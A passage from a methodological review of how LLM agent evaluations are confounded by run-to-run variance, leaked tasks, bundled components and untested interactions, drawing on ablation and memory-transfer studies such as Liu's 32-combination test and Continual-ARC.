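This formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger collection. If researchers care only about these tasks, the score varies less between runs than the formula predicts, because the agent will solve some tasks every time and others never. Comparing two agents task by task gives a more precise result than comparing their totals. Even so, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs on 500 problems. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

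An average can also hide whether an agent is dependable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task and calculated how consistent their results were:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and an agent that solves each task in 60% of runs have the same success rate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second of 0.04. A guideline could therefore make an agent much more predictable, or less so, without changing its success rate.

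Rabanser and colleagues used twelve such measures, covering consistency, resistance to disturbances, ability to predict failure, and safety. Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant. Many models were also still sensitive to how instructions were worded, so a gain measured with one prompt may partly reflect its wording. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it cannot show how memory or critique affects reliability.

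### Leaked tasks and bundled changes

If test tasks, or near copies of them, get into an agent's memory, the agent can succeed by repeating old answers. Suppose an agent without memory solves 50 of 100 tasks, including 15 of the 30 that closely match tasks it practised on. If memory makes it succeed on all 30 and changes nothing else, its score rises from 50% to 65%, but none of that gain would carry over to a new kind of task.

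People can cause the same problem by writing task-specific instructions. In 2024, the agent STeP led the public WebArena ranking with 35.8%. Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written fixed procedures for tasks in the benchmark, such as opening a user's profile by adding a set ending to the web address. This was reasonable because STeP was meant to handle known tasks, but it made the score a poor guide to performance on other websites. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed had, or planned, a suitable set of held-out tasks.

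Developers also tend to add several components at once. A new "memory system" may come with a better prompt, a second attempt and a critic, any of which could explain a gain. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) tested memory and self-reflection separately and together in ScienceWorld. Self-reflection alone nearly matched the complete system, but that module also included a lightweight check for invalid or outdated actions, which may have produced much of the gain.

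Removing one component at a time doesn't always show which one caused a gain. The complete system in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) scored 89.5%, 7.8 points more than a plain agent. Removing its second attempt lowered the score by 7.8 points, and removing its memory lowered it by 6.4 on average. Together, these losses are almost twice the total gain. The two components may have depended on each other, or the estimate for memory may be unreliable, since removing memory raised the score in two of the five repeats.

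### Testing every combination

Researchers can separate the effects of memory, guidelines and critique by testing all eight on-off combinations. They first have to define "off" for each component. An agent needs some history to act, so memory could be "off" when it sees only its last ten steps, and "on" when it also keeps working notes. With guidelines off, the agent could receive irrelevant text of the same length. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) used a similar control when it tested whether coding agents benefit from seeing how many tokens they have left. Agents in the control group saw a message about a log entry instead. In every condition, agents attempted the same 136 tasks four times each.

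All eight agents should have the same token budget. An agent without a critic could spend its unused tokens on further attempts, then choose among the answers without an oracle label. The budget should also include a share of the tokens used to write the guidelines. *COUNTERMEM* (2026), for example, gave several memory methods six million tokens each but did not count training done beforehand.

The final test should use unseen tasks, with the memory bank frozen. Each repeat should build its guidelines from scratch, with the practice tasks in a different order, so that one lucky set of rules doesn't affect every run. The agent without guidelines should also run in each order, because order alone can affect the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena's forum limits how often a user can post, so an agent is more likely to fail if several posting tasks come in a row.

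With 134 tasks and five repeats, the design takes 5,360 runs. Each component is on in half of them, so every run contributes to the estimate for all three. If $Y_{MGC}$ is the success rate, with each index set to 1 for on and 0 for off, the average effect of memory is

$$E_M = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{G,C}\left(Y_{1GC} - Y_{0GC}\right)$$

An interaction is a difference between two such effects, for example the effect of memory with guidelines minus its effect without them. Its standard error is about twice as large, so researchers need more runs to measure it.

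The following success rates are invented.

| | Without critique | With critique |
|---|---|---|
| Neither memory notes nor guidelines | 40% | 44% |
| Memory notes | 50% | 54% |
| Guidelines | 50% | 54% |
| Both | 51% | 55% |

Removing the notes from the complete system lowers the score by one point, removing the guidelines lowers it by one, and removing the critique lowers it by four. Removing both the notes and the guidelines lowers it by 11 points, so the single removals would wrongly suggest that critique matters most and that the other two hardly matter. Perhaps either the notes or the guidelines are enough to remind the agent that order lists have several pages. Adding components one at a time would instead overstate their combined gain, because the separate gains of 10, 10 and 4 points predict a score of 64%, while the complete system reaches 55%.

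Components can also depend on each other, as in the small Reflexion ablation, where reflection helped only when the agent also had tests.

Testing every combination of components takes many runs, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that changing one thing at a time is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. That may be enough to reject a claim, but deciding which components to keep requires knowing how they work together. The same source also recommends a separate comparison on tasks for which the memory contains something relevant. If only a fifth of tasks meet that condition, a 10-point benefit on them will look like a 2-point benefit overall.

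### A published test of 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all combinations of five components: planning instructions, tools, working memory, instructions to reason step by step, and reflection. The study did not test guidelines. The main experiment used the small model Llama 3.1 8B and 100 HotpotQA questions, and Liu repeated selected combinations ten times. Scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and a perfect score is 1.

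| Components | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning and reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

In the single run, removing either reasoning or reflection from the agent that had both lowered its score by more than 0.05. This made both look valuable, but the agent did best with neither. Over ten runs, the interaction between the two shrank to about a third of its size. The combination with planning shows even more clearly how a lucky run can mislead. It had the third-highest score of all 32 combinations in the single run, but the lowest average of the 11 whose averages were published.

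Adding working memory to tools made little difference, with an average of 0.227. The agents could take only four steps, so they had little to remember. The harm from extra components may be limited to small models, since every combination tested with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398.

Liu reports that a simple model, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explains 92% of the variation in scores between the 32 combinations. But the presence or absence of tools alone explains about 86%, so the 92% figure is weak evidence that interactions involving memory and reflection are unimportant.

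Liu also argues that a developer who added components one at a time on GSM8K would stop at tools alone and miss the best combination, but the published scores contradict this. Adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and adding reasoning as well raised it to 43%, the highest score.

### Does experience help with new problems?

A memory can save an agent from solving the same problem twice without making it better at new ones. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures these two effects separately. Its benchmark uses ARC puzzles, in which the agent has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The agent meets each of 25 rules eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid every time, so it can reuse the rule but not the answer.

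The agent can ask for up to eight examples of a rule and submit up to eight wrong answers. Each of these costs one point, and failing the puzzle costs 16. To measure the effect of memory, Lenton and colleagues ran the same agent on the same puzzles with its memory wiped before each one. If the wiped agent spends $U_0$ on average and the agent with memory spends $U$, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

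After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent and gave it two tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar rules and one with 100 unfamiliar rules. The table shows the share saved by two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model | What it carried over | Familiar rules | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | Examples it had paid for, replayed automatically | 44% | −2% |
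| GLM | Its own notes | 25% | 0% |
| GLM | Notes written with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| GLM | A program for each rule, stored automatically | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen | Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned weights | 57% | 29% |

GLM's own notes saved less than keeping the old examples, which requires no understanding of the rule. The 25% is uncertain because it comes from three runs and the paper's main table gives 12%. Retrieval was part of the problem because, as Lorica described, the right rule often failed to reach the model in this case.

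The expert instructions told GLM to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. This produced large savings on repetition, but people had supplied the strategy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern in three agent frameworks, where its memory produced no measurable savings by default but saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules with the expert instructions. None of the text-based methods clearly helped with unfamiliar rules, since the 5% and 7% in the table could both be due to chance.

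Fine-tuning did help with unfamiliar rules, so the test could detect transfer. Qwen learned by imitating GLM, which had access to the expert instructions. Some of what it learned was how to use the agent framework. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the framework, compared with 31 in a simpler loop. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52, so learning to use the framework can't explain the whole gain.

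Notes may transfer better in ordinary work than they did here. A fact about a website's menus can help with many tasks on that site, while each ARC puzzle has its own rule, even though the rules share basic operations. Most of the experiments also used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets, with the puzzles in a single order.

### Controls in the main studies

No study in the table tested every combination of memory, guidelines and critique with equal token budgets. For each study, the last column gives an important remaining limit or alternative explanation.

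| Study | Controls it had | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, on programming | Self-written tests instead of hidden ones; tests and reflection in all four combinations on 50 problems | Extra attempts and cost |
| Huang and colleagues, on self-correction | Results with and without oracle labels; debate and voting with equal numbers of answers | Small samples for some models |
| Agent Workflow Memory | A model judge instead of oracle labels; a subset with one task per template | An old baseline and a fixed task order |
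| ReasoningBank | A model judge instead of oracle labels; lessons from successes tested with and without lessons from failures | A fixed task order |
| Bai and colleagues, on reflections | The same first attempt and number of attempts | Extra tokens for notes |
| SkillsBench | Three attempts per task, with and without skills | No irrelevant text of equal length; tasks chosen because skills mattered |
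| Anchor | Separate practice and test tasks; each filter tested separately | Possibly one lucky set of hints |
| *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* | Repeated runs, a newer baseline and three task orders | No separate baseline for the shuffled orders |
| Kapoor and colleagues, on coding agents | Plain retries, measured costs and five runs | An easy benchmark |
| Liu | All 32 combinations; ten runs of selected ones | Mostly small models, four steps and no guidelines |
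| Lenton and colleagues | Memory wiped between puzzles; equal limits on feedback; unfamiliar rules | Mostly small models and one task order |
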